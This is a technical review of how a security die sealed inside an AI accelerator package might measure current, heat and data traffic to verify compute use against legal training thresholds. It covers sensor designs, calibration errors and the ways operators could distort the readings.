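# Estimating AI compute use with power and activity sensors on a security die inside the chip package

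## What the security die would measure, and why

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centres to train and run AI models. The European Union and California attach legal duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of arithmetic, and proposed international agreements would do the same. But outsiders cannot independently check how much arithmetic an operator's machines did or what it was for.

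One possible remedy is a security die, a small chip that is separate from the accelerator's main chip but sealed into the same package, and simple enough for the parties to an agreement to inspect. Its sensors could record how much current the main chip draws and how much data goes in and out. As of early December 2026, there is no known published test of a security die in this role. The evidence on whether one could work comes instead from counters on the accelerator itself, probes on its power cables, and simulated meters for whole data centres.

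### Inside the package

In a current data-centre accelerator, the package is a sealed unit that holds one or more compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and, beside them, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory stores the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and other working data. The dies and stacks usually sit on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring fine enough to carry the heavy traffic between them. The interposer rests on a substrate, which connects to the circuit board through thousands of contacts on its underside.

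Many of those contacts carry only power and ground. The transistors run at roughly a volt or less, so a chip that draws several hundred watts needs several hundred amperes, far more than a few pins could carry. Other contacts serve the external links, which connect the chip to the host computer over PCI Express and, on NVIDIA's products, to neighbouring accelerators over NVLink. Traffic to more distant machines goes through a network card outside the package.

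A security die placed among these parts could tap the power delivery network (the regulators, wiring and capacitors that bring current to the transistors), or it could sit on the path data takes in and out of the compute die.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the nearest published design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An auditable chip called the guarantee processor monitors an accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure either shows signs of tampering or disables the accelerator in response. Because the checks run locally, the processor can issue a signed certificate of compliance while keeping the details of the model private. The processor could be a standalone chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others), a plug-in device or a modified network card. In the "interlock"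 variant, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the processor or a buffer that the processor can read directly. Petrie and Aarne list power among the useful measurements because an operator can hardly falsify it without physical changes. They mention an external add-on prototype that uses high-resolution power readings. Hardware integrated by the manufacturer would come much later. They estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work for such accelerators to displace older ones in frontier development.

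### Operations, training and inference

An operation is one arithmetic step that the hardware executes. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a step on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation, and a multiply-add counts as two. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) count the operations that the hardware executes, which can differ from the number that the algorithm requires. For instance, a training run executes more operations if it recomputes intermediate results to save memory. Counting executed operations suits a power sensor because each one uses energy, whether or not the algorithm requires it.

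Utilization is the share of an accelerator's peak operation rate that a workload achieves. The peak depends on the number format. NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020, can reach 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and twice that on 8-bit integers, so the same rate can be full utilization in one format and half in another. NVIDIA's telemetry also includes a figure called GPU utilization, but that is the share of time some program was running on the chip, so it can be 100% while the chip does little arithmetic.

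In each training step, the accelerator computes the model's output for a batch of data (the forward pass), works back through the model to find how each weight affected the error (the backward pass), and changes the weights (the optimizer update). When many accelerators train one model together, they also exchange gradients, the corrections that the backward pass produces. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. For a language model, it has two phases: prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which generates the answer piece by piece. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the arithmetic of the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same data.

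### Why agreements count operations

A regulator would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into training it, but capabilities are hard to measure in advance and easy to dispute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that computation is more practical to regulate because large training runs need conspicuous physical infrastructure, governments can restrict access to the chips, and a rule can specify a number of operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat the size of a training run as a proxy for risk. The proxy is loose because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and a threshold on training misses capability gained by using more computation for inference.

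Two compute thresholds matter most at present. The first is in the EU AI Act, under which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The figure is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. The European Commission can change the figure by delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

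California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European one. A US executive order used the same figure until it was rescinded in January 2025. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed SB 53 as current law on 17 November 2026. Read literally, the Californian count includes integer arithmetic and the European count does not, which matters for a sensor.

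Both thresholds rely on developers' own reports. Ansari found in April 2026 that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking a reported training total or confirming that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Moses describes California's transparency duties as mainly disclosures that developers write. The state may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, but these are not yet law.

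One security die could measure only its own package's share of a training run, which would be small. At its 16-bit peak, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to execute 10^25 operations. Developers reach that total by using many accelerators at once. Meta, for example, trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000. Calculating a legal total therefore requires adding up operations across many packages and many weeks.

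### Three questions about a record

A verifier might ask how many operations ran, whether they were for training or inference, and whether the record matches what the operator declared. These questions are easy to confuse, but an instrument that is good for answering one can be useless for another.

Suppose an operator declares that an accelerator spent twelve hours serving a chatbot and twelve hours idle. If it served the chatbot for eighteen hours, the number of operations would be higher than declared, although all of the work was inference. If it trained a model for part of the day and served the chatbot for less time, the number of operations may match the declaration, but the type of work would not. If it served a different model of similar size to undeclared customers, both may match, and only a comparison with the declared workload has a chance of revealing the difference.

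Estimating the number of operations requires a calibrated total of energy, or of something else that grows with the work. Energy is an indirect measure because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data values, the movement of data and the voltage, all of which the operator can influence. Identifying the type of work requires little calibration, because it relies on patterns over time, such as the regular rhythm of training steps. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from inference with a current probe on the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, using features that ignore the absolute strength of the signal. Their results are not evidence that a verifier can count operations, because the probe does not respond to steady current and so could not have measured total energy.

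Matching a declaration also requires a trustworthy example of the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier first records the accelerator's supply current during permitted activity only, here inference and idling, and later flags any stretch of current that departs from those recordings. The method needs no examples of training, but the recordings must contain only permitted activity. When Kimpson mixed training into them, the check could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. That experiment, too, used a cable probe on a single H200.

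What a verifier needs to know depends on the agreement. For a ban on training in a particular facility, the verifier needs to know the type of work. For a threshold like Europe's or California's, the verifier needs the type of work, the number of operations, and some way to attribute training on many machines to one model. Scher and Thiergart describe a third arrangement, compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Compute accounting relies mainly on matching records to declarations.

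### Where to put the sensor

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists power, thermal and network measurements among the ways to verify how chips are used. It would require hardware to be switched off where verification cannot give enough assurance. The treaty does not specify where the power sensor should go, and researchers have tried three places.

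The cheapest source of readings is the accelerator's own telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's interface for such readings, on nine models of GPU (graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator). The operator controls the software that handles these readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could be used to fabricate them, or to replay a record of permitted work while something else runs. A probe on the board's power cables avoids that software, as does a meter on the building's electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies such a meter in simulation, with the aim of detecting the shared rhythm of many accelerators training together.

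| Vantage point | What it records | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own telemetry | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCI Express traffic | The operator's software can forge or replay it | Rahman and Tajdari: tests on nine GPU models |
| Probe on the board's power cables | Current into one accelerator card, up to millions of samples a second | One mixed signal; the verifier needs guarded access to every card | Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson: one H200 in each study |
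| Facility meter | Power of a whole site, a few samples a second | Coarse; all machines blend into one reading | Kimpson and colleagues: simulation only |
| Security die in the package | Potentially, current to separate dies and data traffic between them | Needs new hardware, and everything rests on its integrity | No published test found |

The die's advantages have to be inferred from its position. A cable probe measures a single current that combines the draw of the compute dies, the memory and the board's own losses. A sensor inside the package might measure the compute die's supply separately from the memory's, and close enough to the transistors to detect quick changes before the board's regulators and capacitors smooth them out. The security die could compare those readings with a record of data traffic, which would help where power alone is ambiguous. It could also sign its measurements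 before they leave the package, and an operator would have to open the package to remove it.

A security die would take longer to deploy than cable probes and facility meters, which verifiers could fit to existing data centres, because it has to go into new accelerators with the manufacturer's help. Trust is also a problem. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification through the security features of AI chips faces severe, unsolved problems, partly because makers of high-performance chips tend to neglect good security practice. A separate die would address some of these problems, since it can be small, slow and open to inspection in a way that a leading compute die cannot, but it would still share a package with hardware that the verifier does not trust. Ansari rates the broader idea of metering operations on the chip as requiring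 further research, and notes a lack of functional prototypes.

### What the operator controls

How well this monitoring works depends on who operates the chips. A company that keeps poor records is easier to monitor than a state trying to hide a training run, which is the case the treaty proposals are meant to address. The threat model should follow the one in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's study of covert compute. The operator chooses the software, data and number formats, sets the clock speeds and decides when the machine idles. It may also know how the detector works and shape its workload accordingly. The verifier receives the sensor record and the operator's declaration.

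The verifier's one fixed assumption is that the security die's readings are authentic, meaning that the operator cannot alter the sensors, change the record or substitute an old one. This is a large assumption, and if it is false, better analysis of the readings cannot make up for it. Petrie and Aarne list firmware flaws, physical tampering and back doors added during design or manufacture as possible ways around a guarantee processor. They also warn that a state subject to verification might help to design the hardware that monitors it.

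Authentic readings can still mislead, because an operator who cannot tamper with the meter can change what it records, for example by running operations that draw less power or by inserting pauses into training. The assumption also applies only to what the security die measures itself. If the compute die passes it a count of operations, the security die's signature proves only that it received that count, not that the count is accurate. The readings do not cover accelerators without a security die. Scher and Thiergart therefore put locating the chips before any check on what they are doing.

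## Measuring power from inside the package

To record energy, a security die needs a sensor that responds to the compute die's current, and the sensor's position along the power supply path determines what it can measure. Energy in joules is voltage times current, added up over time, so an absolute figure requires calibrated measurements of both, with no gaps. Some sensors that would fit easily into a package show only whether activity rose or fell.

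### The path of the current

An accelerator on a plug-in card receives most of its power through 12-volt cables, plus up to 75 watts through the slot (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023, *Part-time Power Measurements*). Voltage regulators on the board lower the voltage to about 0.8 volts. The current then spreads through the board's copper layers, enters the package through contacts on its underside, and crosses the substrate. It rises through vertical connections in the interposer to the compute die, where a mesh of fine wires feeds the transistors.

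Capacitors along the power path meet sudden demands for current until the regulators catch up. Quick changes in current are therefore strongest near the transistors, while slow ones reach back to the cables. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes the same pattern in terms of impedance, the opposition a path offers to a changing current. The regulators and board components dominate the impedance at low frequencies, and the interposer and on-chip wiring dominate it at very high frequencies.

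A security die could be wired in series with the compute die, so that the compute die's current passes through its sensor, or it could take its reading at a voltage regulator. It could also be wired in parallel, connected to the same supply rail (the set of conductors at one supply voltage) without carrying the compute die's current. Or it could have no electrical connection to that rail and sit close enough to the compute die to warm up with it.

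### In series with the supply

The usual way to measure a direct current is to pass it through a shunt, a resistor with a small, accurately known resistance. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage across the shunt divided by that resistance. An amplifier enlarges the shunt voltage and a converter digitizes it. A second converter reads the supply voltage, and multiplying the supply voltage by the current gives the power in watts. The method works for both steady and changing currents, and readings every few microseconds are practical.

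On the compute die's own rail, the trouble is the size of the current. For an accelerator that draws 1,000 W at 0.8 V, with a series resistance of 10 micro-ohms:

- Current: 1,000 W ÷ 0.8 V = 1,250 A
- Voltage drop: 1,250 A × 0.00001 Ω = 12.5 mV
- Power lost as heat: (1,250 A)² × 0.00001 Ω ≈ 16 W

The shunt would waste about 1.6% of the accelerator's power and lower its supply voltage by the same fraction. The regulator could raise its output to compensate, but not instantly. Siemens' *Detect, diagnose, and debug using sensors and functional monitoring*, a vendor's post from March 2026, describes AI workloads whose current draw jumps by hundreds of amperes within nanoseconds, on supplies that are falling below 0.8 V. The shunt would add 3 mV to the voltage dip caused by a 300 A jump, on a rail where designers already struggle to keep the voltage steady.

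A smaller resistance wastes less power but gives a weaker signal. At 1 micro-ohm the loss is only 1.6 W, but a 1% change in load changes the reading by 12.5 microvolts. An amplifier would have to detect that change next to a chip switching very large currents.

A small security die could not carry 1,250 A itself. A more plausible design would leave the current in the package's existing copper and run two thin wires from the ends of a short stretch of it to the security die, which would measure the voltage between them and calculate the current. This adds no loss, because the copper's resistance is there anyway. But that resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a 25-degree error in the temperature estimate causes a 10% error in the current. The current also divides among many parallel paths, and one stretch of copper may carry a changing share of the total as different parts of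 the compute die become busy. This design is an inference from circuit theory, with no known test in an accelerator package.

### At the voltage regulator

The fraction of power that a shunt wastes equals its voltage drop divided by the supply voltage. The same 12.5 mV drop that wastes 1.6% of the power at 0.8 V wastes only 0.1% at 12 V. In the example, 1,000 W at 12 V is 83 A, so a 150 micro-ohm shunt would produce the 12.5 mV signal and waste about 1 W. This lower loss is a good reason to measure before the regulator, as NVIDIA's card designs do. Yang and his colleagues took apart an RTX 2060 Super and found shunts between the power connector and the regulators. These were 5 milliohms each, about 33 times the resistance of the shunt in this example.

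A power reading on the input side of the regulator includes the regulator's own losses. If the regulator is 90% efficient, it draws 1,111 W to deliver 1,000 W. Efficiency changes with load and temperature, so the verifier would need to know how it varies to calculate the power the compute die received.

On the output side, the regulator's inductors can serve as shunts. A typical regulator has many identical phases, each of which switches its input on and off and smooths the result through an inductor, a coil with a little resistance. The coil's voltage swings with the switching, so a sensor cannot read the current from it directly. Designers therefore connect a resistor and a capacitor in series across the coil and choose them so that their time constant (resistance times capacitance) matches the coil's (inductance divided by resistance). The voltage on the capacitor then equals the phase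 current times the coil's resistance. Suppose 25 phases share the 1,250 A equally, and each coil has 0.2 milliohms of resistance. Each phase then carries 50 A and gives a 10 mV signal. The coils together lose 12.5 W, which they would lose even without the measurement. The reading can follow changes over a few microseconds. Because the coils are copper, the reading still needs a temperature correction.

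Regulator sensing may therefore be easier because the current is already divided into manageable parts and the resistance is already in place. However, most regulators sit on the board, outside the package that holds the security die. The US patent application *Runtime Security Monitoring of Hardware* (2024) describes three layouts for a package with several dies: regulators only on the board, an additional regulator die inside the package, and a small linear regulator on each die. A regulator die inside the package could sit beside the security die, or the two could be one component. In the layout with linear regulators, each regulator itself uses less than 1% of the load current, so the current entering it is almost exactly the current its die draws.

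If the regulator's controller sends the security die a finished power reading, the security die's signature does not guarantee that the reading is accurate. Connecting the security die directly to the regulator's coils avoids this problem. Building the regulator into the security die would too, but then a fault in the security die could stop the accelerator, and the die would no longer be small and simple. Neither design requires the security die to use the newest manufacturing process. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) modelled the cost of separate security dies made in a 65-nanometre process alongside main dies at 7 nanometres. The paper did not consider power sensors, but older processes generally suit analogue circuits, and their larger features are easier to inspect.

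### On the same supply rail

A security die in parallel with the compute die shares part of the compute die's supply path but does not carry its current. When the compute die draws more current, the voltage along the shared path drops, and the security die's supply voltage drops slightly too. Digital circuits slow down when their supply voltage falls, so ordinary logic can measure the drop.

A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop can never settle, so it keeps flipping at a rate that depends on the voltage. A counter counts the flips in a fixed time, and a lower count means a lower average voltage over that time. A time-to-digital converter is faster and can take a new sample every few nanoseconds. It sends a signal edge down a chain of identical delay elements and records how far the edge has travelled after one clock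 tick.

Both sensors measure voltage. Converting a voltage dip to amperes requires knowing the impedance of the shared path, which varies with frequency and with the position of the active circuits. Estimating total energy is harder still because the regulator acts to restore the voltage after each change. A compute die running steadily at full power may cause almost no dip, so these sensors respond mainly to changes in activity. Software can also change the regulator's target voltage, which shifts the reading even if the workload stays the same.

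Some purposes do not require a measurement in watts. In the patent application, a security die uses a time-to-digital converter to learn the normal pattern of voltage on the shared rail. A machine-learning model predicts each next sample, and the die raises an alarm when the prediction errors build up.

### Experiments between dies

The most thorough measurements come from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose logic circuits the user can rearrange. The largest contain several dies side by side on an interposer. In *Reading Between the Dies* (2019), Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer showed that a circuit on one die could send data to a circuit on another through their shared power supply. They tested five Xilinx chips with three dies each, one on a local board, two in Amazon's cloud and two in Huawei's.

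The sender was a block of 4,000 to 6,000 ring oscillators that switched on and off together. The receiver was a set of 25 ring oscillators on a different die, and the researchers counted their flips over intervals of 0.4 to 1 microsecond. Switching on the sender lowered the counts by a few in roughly a thousand. For each bit, the sender was on for one interval and off for the next, or the reverse, and the receiver compared the two counts. This method sent 1.17 million bits a second on the local board, 781,000 on Huawei's and 488,000 on Amazon's, with error rates below 0.1% on all three. With a whole die between the sender and receiver, the signal was weaker but the error rate stayed below 0.1%.

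Accuracy fell as the sender got smaller, from above 99.9% with 500 oscillators in each of its groups to about 97% with 250 and about 75% with 100. In another test on the local board, the sender switched on one to eight larger groups at a time, and the receiver detected how many were on. This raised the rate to 4.6 million bits a second, with 2.4% errors at best.

This last test is the closest to what a verifier would want, because the receiver measured the amount of activity on an eight-step scale. But the conditions were favorable. The sender cooperated, and each reading was paired with a reference reading taken less than a microsecond apart with the sender off. Giechaskiel and colleagues used pairs because fixed thresholds differed between oscillators, needed calibration and shifted with the environment. An accelerator that runs for hours without pausing provides no such reference reading.

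The compute die in an accelerator package draws far more current than the FPGA circuits did, which would help a sensor detect its activity. But the package also has much more capacitance smoothing the supply, and the dies might not share power rails, both of which would make sensing harder. The FPGA result makes cross-die sensing plausible in an accelerator, but it does not show how accurate the sensing would be.

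In 2025, Monfared and colleagues used a similar three-die FPGA but stimulated the shared power supply themselves, using circuits on the trusted die that waste power at chosen frequencies. Time-to-digital converters on the same die record how the supply responds. The response differed between an encryption circuit, a signal-processing circuit and a small neural network on the adjacent die, with 500 recordings of each. It also changed when they rerouted the wiring of a single design two dies away. They report that the responses were statistically separable, but they don't report a data rate or a classification error.

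*ChipletQuake* identifies which circuits are present, even when they are idle, but not which workload they are running. Identifying circuits can reveal a new application on an FPGA, because a new application means new circuits there, but an accelerator runs training and inference on the same circuits. The technique would be more useful for checking that nobody has altered the package. Monfared and colleagues suggest that it could be extended to circuits in operation, and describe passive voltage sensing between dies as noisy and imprecise.

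A sensor may not need to share a rail. Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026), in *Spying Across Chiplets*, simulated a metal plate 50 micrometres square on one die, facing a power line on another across 20 micrometres of air. The plate picked up enough signal to recover an 8-bit secret key from 256 simulated recordings. The signal through such a capacitive link follows the rate of change of the current, so the researchers rebuilt the current's shape by adding up successive samples, which leaves an unknown constant. That constant is the average current, which hardly matters for breaking a key but is what a verifier needs to estimate energy. The simulation also left out the capacitors that real supply lines use to suppress such signals, and Di Natale and colleagues advise caution about the signal's strength.

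### Sensing only heat

Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a package leaves as heat, so temperature is also a measure of power. The common sensor is a silicon diode, whose voltage at a fixed current falls by about 2 mV for each degree of warming. Better circuits apply two currents in turn and measure the difference between the two voltages, which depends on the temperature and the ratio of the currents but hardly at all on the individual diode.

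A diode on the security die measures absolute temperature. Converting that to watts requires the coolant temperature and the thermal resistance between the chip and the coolant. If each watt warms the die by 0.04 degrees, 1,000 W warms it by 40 degrees, and a 2-degree error in the coolant temperature becomes a 50 W error. The operator, who runs the cooling system, could cause such an error. The diode is also some distance from the compute die, whose heat reaches it late and mixed with heat from the memory.

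Temperature also changes slowly. Giechaskiel and colleagues put earlier thermal channels on FPGAs at less than one bit a second. Tian and Szefer (2019) showed in *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs* that the next user of an FPGA could still detect heat from the previous user's work. On a security die, this lingering heat would blur the record of short jobs. But a diode could provide a rough check on a current sensor, since an operator who made the current reading too low would still have to remove the heat.

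The table compares how the sensors might work in a package. The ring oscillator's speed comes from the FPGA tests, and all the other entries are inferences from how such sensors normally behave.

| Sensor | What it measures | Speed | Absolute energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt or package copper | Current | Microseconds | Yes, with calibration and a voltage reading |
| Regulator inductor | Current in each phase | A few microseconds | Yes, with temperature correction |
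| Ring oscillator | Average supply voltage | 0.4 to 1 microsecond | No, relative activity |
| Time-to-digital converter | Momentary supply voltage | Nanoseconds | No, relative activity |
| Capacitive plate | Rate of change of current | Nanoseconds or less | No, the average is lost |
| Temperature diode | Temperature | Milliseconds to seconds | Roughly, if the cooling is known |

### How accurate built-in readings are

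Shunts on the board are a guide to what a shunt in the package might achieve. Yang and colleagues tested the built-in power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. They also placed a separate meter between the power supply and the card for about 20 of these GPUs.

NVIDIA's documentation put the error in the built-in power reading at ±5 W, but comparison with a power meter showed an error of about ±5%, which is ±35 W on a 700 W accelerator. A proportional error is plausible because manufacturers specify a shunt resistor's resistance to within a percentage. The slope of the error differed from card to card, with no pattern by model or maker. On each card, however, the relation between the built-in reading and the meter was almost perfectly linear. An RTX 3090 tested at seven power levels fitted a line with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

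The meter's rated error of half an ampere is 4% of the current at 150 W, so it was poorly suited to checking small errors at light loads. It also did not measure the slot's 3.3 V supply, which can provide up to 10 W. Neither limitation would readily explain why results differed between cards of the same model.

Much larger errors came from timing. On the A100 and H100, the reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When an A100's load rose and fell over a period of 100 milliseconds, the energy errors had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Across nine ordinary programs, including three AI workloads, uncorrected readings from a single run of each program gave an average energy error of 39%. Repeating the program, adding short delays to shift its timing, and discarding the first readings cut the average error to about 5%. Correcting for the individual card's slope and offset then removed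 nearly all of the remaining error.

So the shunts were good instruments, but their readings were poorly processed. A security die could avoid this mistake by adding up energy continuously, which would also leave the operator no predictable gaps in measurement in which to schedule work. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that manufacturers' interfaces still typically return averages at low rates, which has led researchers to make their test programs far longer than is realistic.

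More recent work has broadly kept the 5% figure. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) relies on built-in readings after checking those from two devices against power measured at the wall. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) is among the first studies to examine on-chip and off-chip sensors together on AMD's MI250X and MI300 accelerators.

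More precise reference meters exist, but they measure more than the accelerator. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared built-in H100 readings with a laboratory meter accurate to about 0.1%. That meter was on a whole server's power supplies, so its readings also included the power used by two processors and 2,000 GB of memory, and the losses in the supplies.

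### Calibration, drift and ageing

The error on each card is nearly linear, so calibration is simple in principle. A technician applies two or more known loads, compares the readings with a trusted meter, and stores the slope and offset for that unit. A sensor in the package would have to be calibrated after assembly, because the resistance of the copper depends on how the package was put together. The verifier would need to witness the calibration or be able to repeat it.

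Errors in the slope matter most over a long period. Kimpson and colleagues leave measurement noise out of their analysis because random noise averages away over a long enough record, but a slope error persists. If a sensor reads 5% low on an accelerator that runs at 1,000 W for 30 days, its total leaves out 36 of 720 kilowatt-hours, and it will leave out the same fraction next month. An offset matters more at light loads. With the 10 micro-ohm shunt, an amplifier error of 10 microvolts changes the current reading by 1 A, which is less than 0.1% of the current at full load and 0.8% at a tenth of full load.

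When a verifier adds up readings from thousands of packages, errors that vary randomly between packages partly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as a faulty reference meter or a wrong temperature correction, do not.

Sensors also lose calibration as they age. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *How Secure Are Analog Circuits?* describes on-chip sensors becoming noisier, less precise and biased over time. Delay sensors have a particular problem because transistors slow down with use, and a slowed ring oscillator gives the same count as a new one at a lower voltage. In *Scaling GenAI Training and Inference Chips with Runtime Monitoring*, proteanTecs, which sells on-chip monitors, objects that circuits built to imitate the main chip's timing age differently from the original. A security die would not need such a circuit, but its sensor would still have to stay calibrated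 for years. Neither source gives the size of the drift.

Slow disturbances appear even over much shorter times. When Giechaskiel and colleagues lengthened their counting window on the local board to about a tenth of a millisecond, the signal grew, but errors rose to around 1.1% because changes in the surroundings had more time to obscure it.

One possible remedy is for the security die to check itself by switching a small known load on and off at a chosen rate, much as *ChipletQuake* does, and looking for the expected response in its own readings. If 1 A of this test current passes through the 10 micro-ohm resistance, it adds only 10 microvolts, but averaging over many cycles can recover a regular signal from noise. A change in the response would reveal a change in the resistance or the amplifier. This is speculative, and an operator's workload might interfere with the test by accident or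 by design.

### Rails that the sensor would miss

Even a perfect sensor on the compute die's main rail would miss much of the package's power consumption. The largest omission is usually the high-bandwidth memory, whose stacks have their own supplies. Monfared and colleagues note that an interposer can provide separate power planes for core logic, input and output, high-speed links and memory interfaces. A sensor on the core logic's plane would therefore miss the energy used by external links and by moving data to and from memory. It would also miss losses in the board's regulators.

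Whether this is a defect depends on what the verifier wants to learn. Excluding power that is not used for arithmetic helps with counting operations. The memory's power helps with recognising the type of work, because in the decode phase of inference the accelerator reads the model's weights repeatedly while doing relatively little arithmetic. A verifier who wanted to do both would need a sensor on each rail, and a package with two compute dies might need one for each die.

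The verifier would also have to test which power rails a reading covers. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a GPU and a conventional processor in one package. Yang and colleagues ran work on the processor alone, on the GPU alone, and on both. The reading labelled as the GPU's instantaneous power rose in all three cases, so it included the processor and, they presume, the memory. The separate one-second average reading tracked the GPU. If one reading covers several rails, a verifier could mistake processor work for GPU activity or subtract the wrong amount for memory.

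## What distorts the power reading

An accurate sensor on the right rail can still give a misleading record, because power draw does not always follow the amount of computation. Capacitors smooth out changes in power before they reach the sensor, and the chip's own power management adds changes that do not come from the workload. Data-centre operators also deliberately flatten the power draw of training to protect the electricity grid, and an operator could use similar methods to conceal its activity.

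### Filtering

The capacitors along the power path weaken quick changes in current more than slow ones. In the simplest model, the path multiplies the size of a swing at frequency f by 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²), where the cutoff frequency f_c depends on the path's resistance and capacitance. A swing at ten times the cutoff reaches the upstream side at about a tenth of its original size. This filtering changes the shape of the record but hardly changes the energy total, because a capacitor must later regain the charge it supplied. It therefore mainly makes the type of work harder to recognise.

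So far, the board's filtering does not seem to remove much that a verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp first sampled the H200's current 100 million times a second and found little above 1 MHz. The signals from AI workloads were mostly below about 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 of the main recordings hardly affected the classifier. But their cable probe could not detect anything the board had already filtered out. A sensor inside the package might pick up faster patterns, but there is no evidence yet that these would help a verifier.

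Current fluctuations too fast for the converter to record can also distort the reading. A converter can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, and anything faster appears as a false slow signal, an effect called aliasing. Kimpson sampled about 200,000 times a second with no filter to block fluctuations above 100 kHz. During training, aliasing added at most 0.32% to the variance of the recording. At idle, when the true signal is weak, the false signal's variance could be up to 13 times as large as the true signal's. A sensor near the transistors would pick up more of these fast fluctuations, so a security die would probably need an analogue filter before its converter.

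The meter also filters the signal by averaging it over a window of τ seconds, which multiplies the size of a swing at frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For a swing that repeats once a second, a 0.1-second window keeps 98% of it and a 0.5-second window keeps 64%. A one-second window removes it entirely, because the window always covers exactly one cycle. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated facility, a one-second window reduced the detection of training from nearly every run to 32%. A delivery path that suppressed at least 90% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45% and 63%, while one that suppressed half of the swing made almost no difference.

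A security die that reported only one energy total per second could measure energy perfectly and still miss the repeating pattern in power use during training. It would also need to record power at shorter intervals.

### Clock, voltage and temperature

Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert compute, start from the standard model of a chip's power:

P = αCV²f + V·I_leak + P_fixed

The first term is the power used to switch transistors. C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. I_leak is the current that leaks through transistors even when they are off, and P_fixed is other power that does not depend on the workload.

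The chip's power manager raises and lowers the clock and voltage together to stay within limits on power and temperature. Slowing the clock alone cuts switching power and the rate of work in the same proportion, so the switching energy per operation stays the same. Lowering the voltage reduces that energy, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the voltage varies by about 10% in either direction, so the same operation can take (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5 times as much switching energy at the top of the range as at the bottom. They could not measure this because they could not fix the clock on their computing cluster.

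Such a change may have nothing to do with the job. NVIDIA is previewing software, part of its DSX MaxLPS system, that allocates power dynamically instead of assigning a fixed amount. If software like this lowered one accelerator's power limit to free power for another, the first accelerator's job would run more slowly and probably use less energy per operation.

Leakage rises steeply with temperature, so a hot chip draws more power than a cold one for the same work. The built-in counter on an idle A100 read 62.9 W when the card was cold and 96.2 W just after a heavy workload. The reading fell to 76.5 W over five consecutive measurements. Cooling probably explains part of the fall, but the clock may also have slowed, and Kimpson and colleagues did not separate the two effects. A verifier who subtracted the cold idle reading from the hot chip's reading would attribute about 33 W to operations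 that never ran.

Power management can also make the power reading oscillate. A control loop repeatedly measures power and adjusts the chip, and if its corrections arrive late, it can keep overshooting in both directions. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that they attribute to the card's power-management loop. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not at idle or under constant load.

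The detector looks for training between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it can mistake other oscillations in that range for training. In simulations of a strong 0.4 Hz oscillation with no training, each of three classification methods reported training in at least 97% of cases. The methods could still tell simulated training from simulated inference when a weaker oscillation was added to both.

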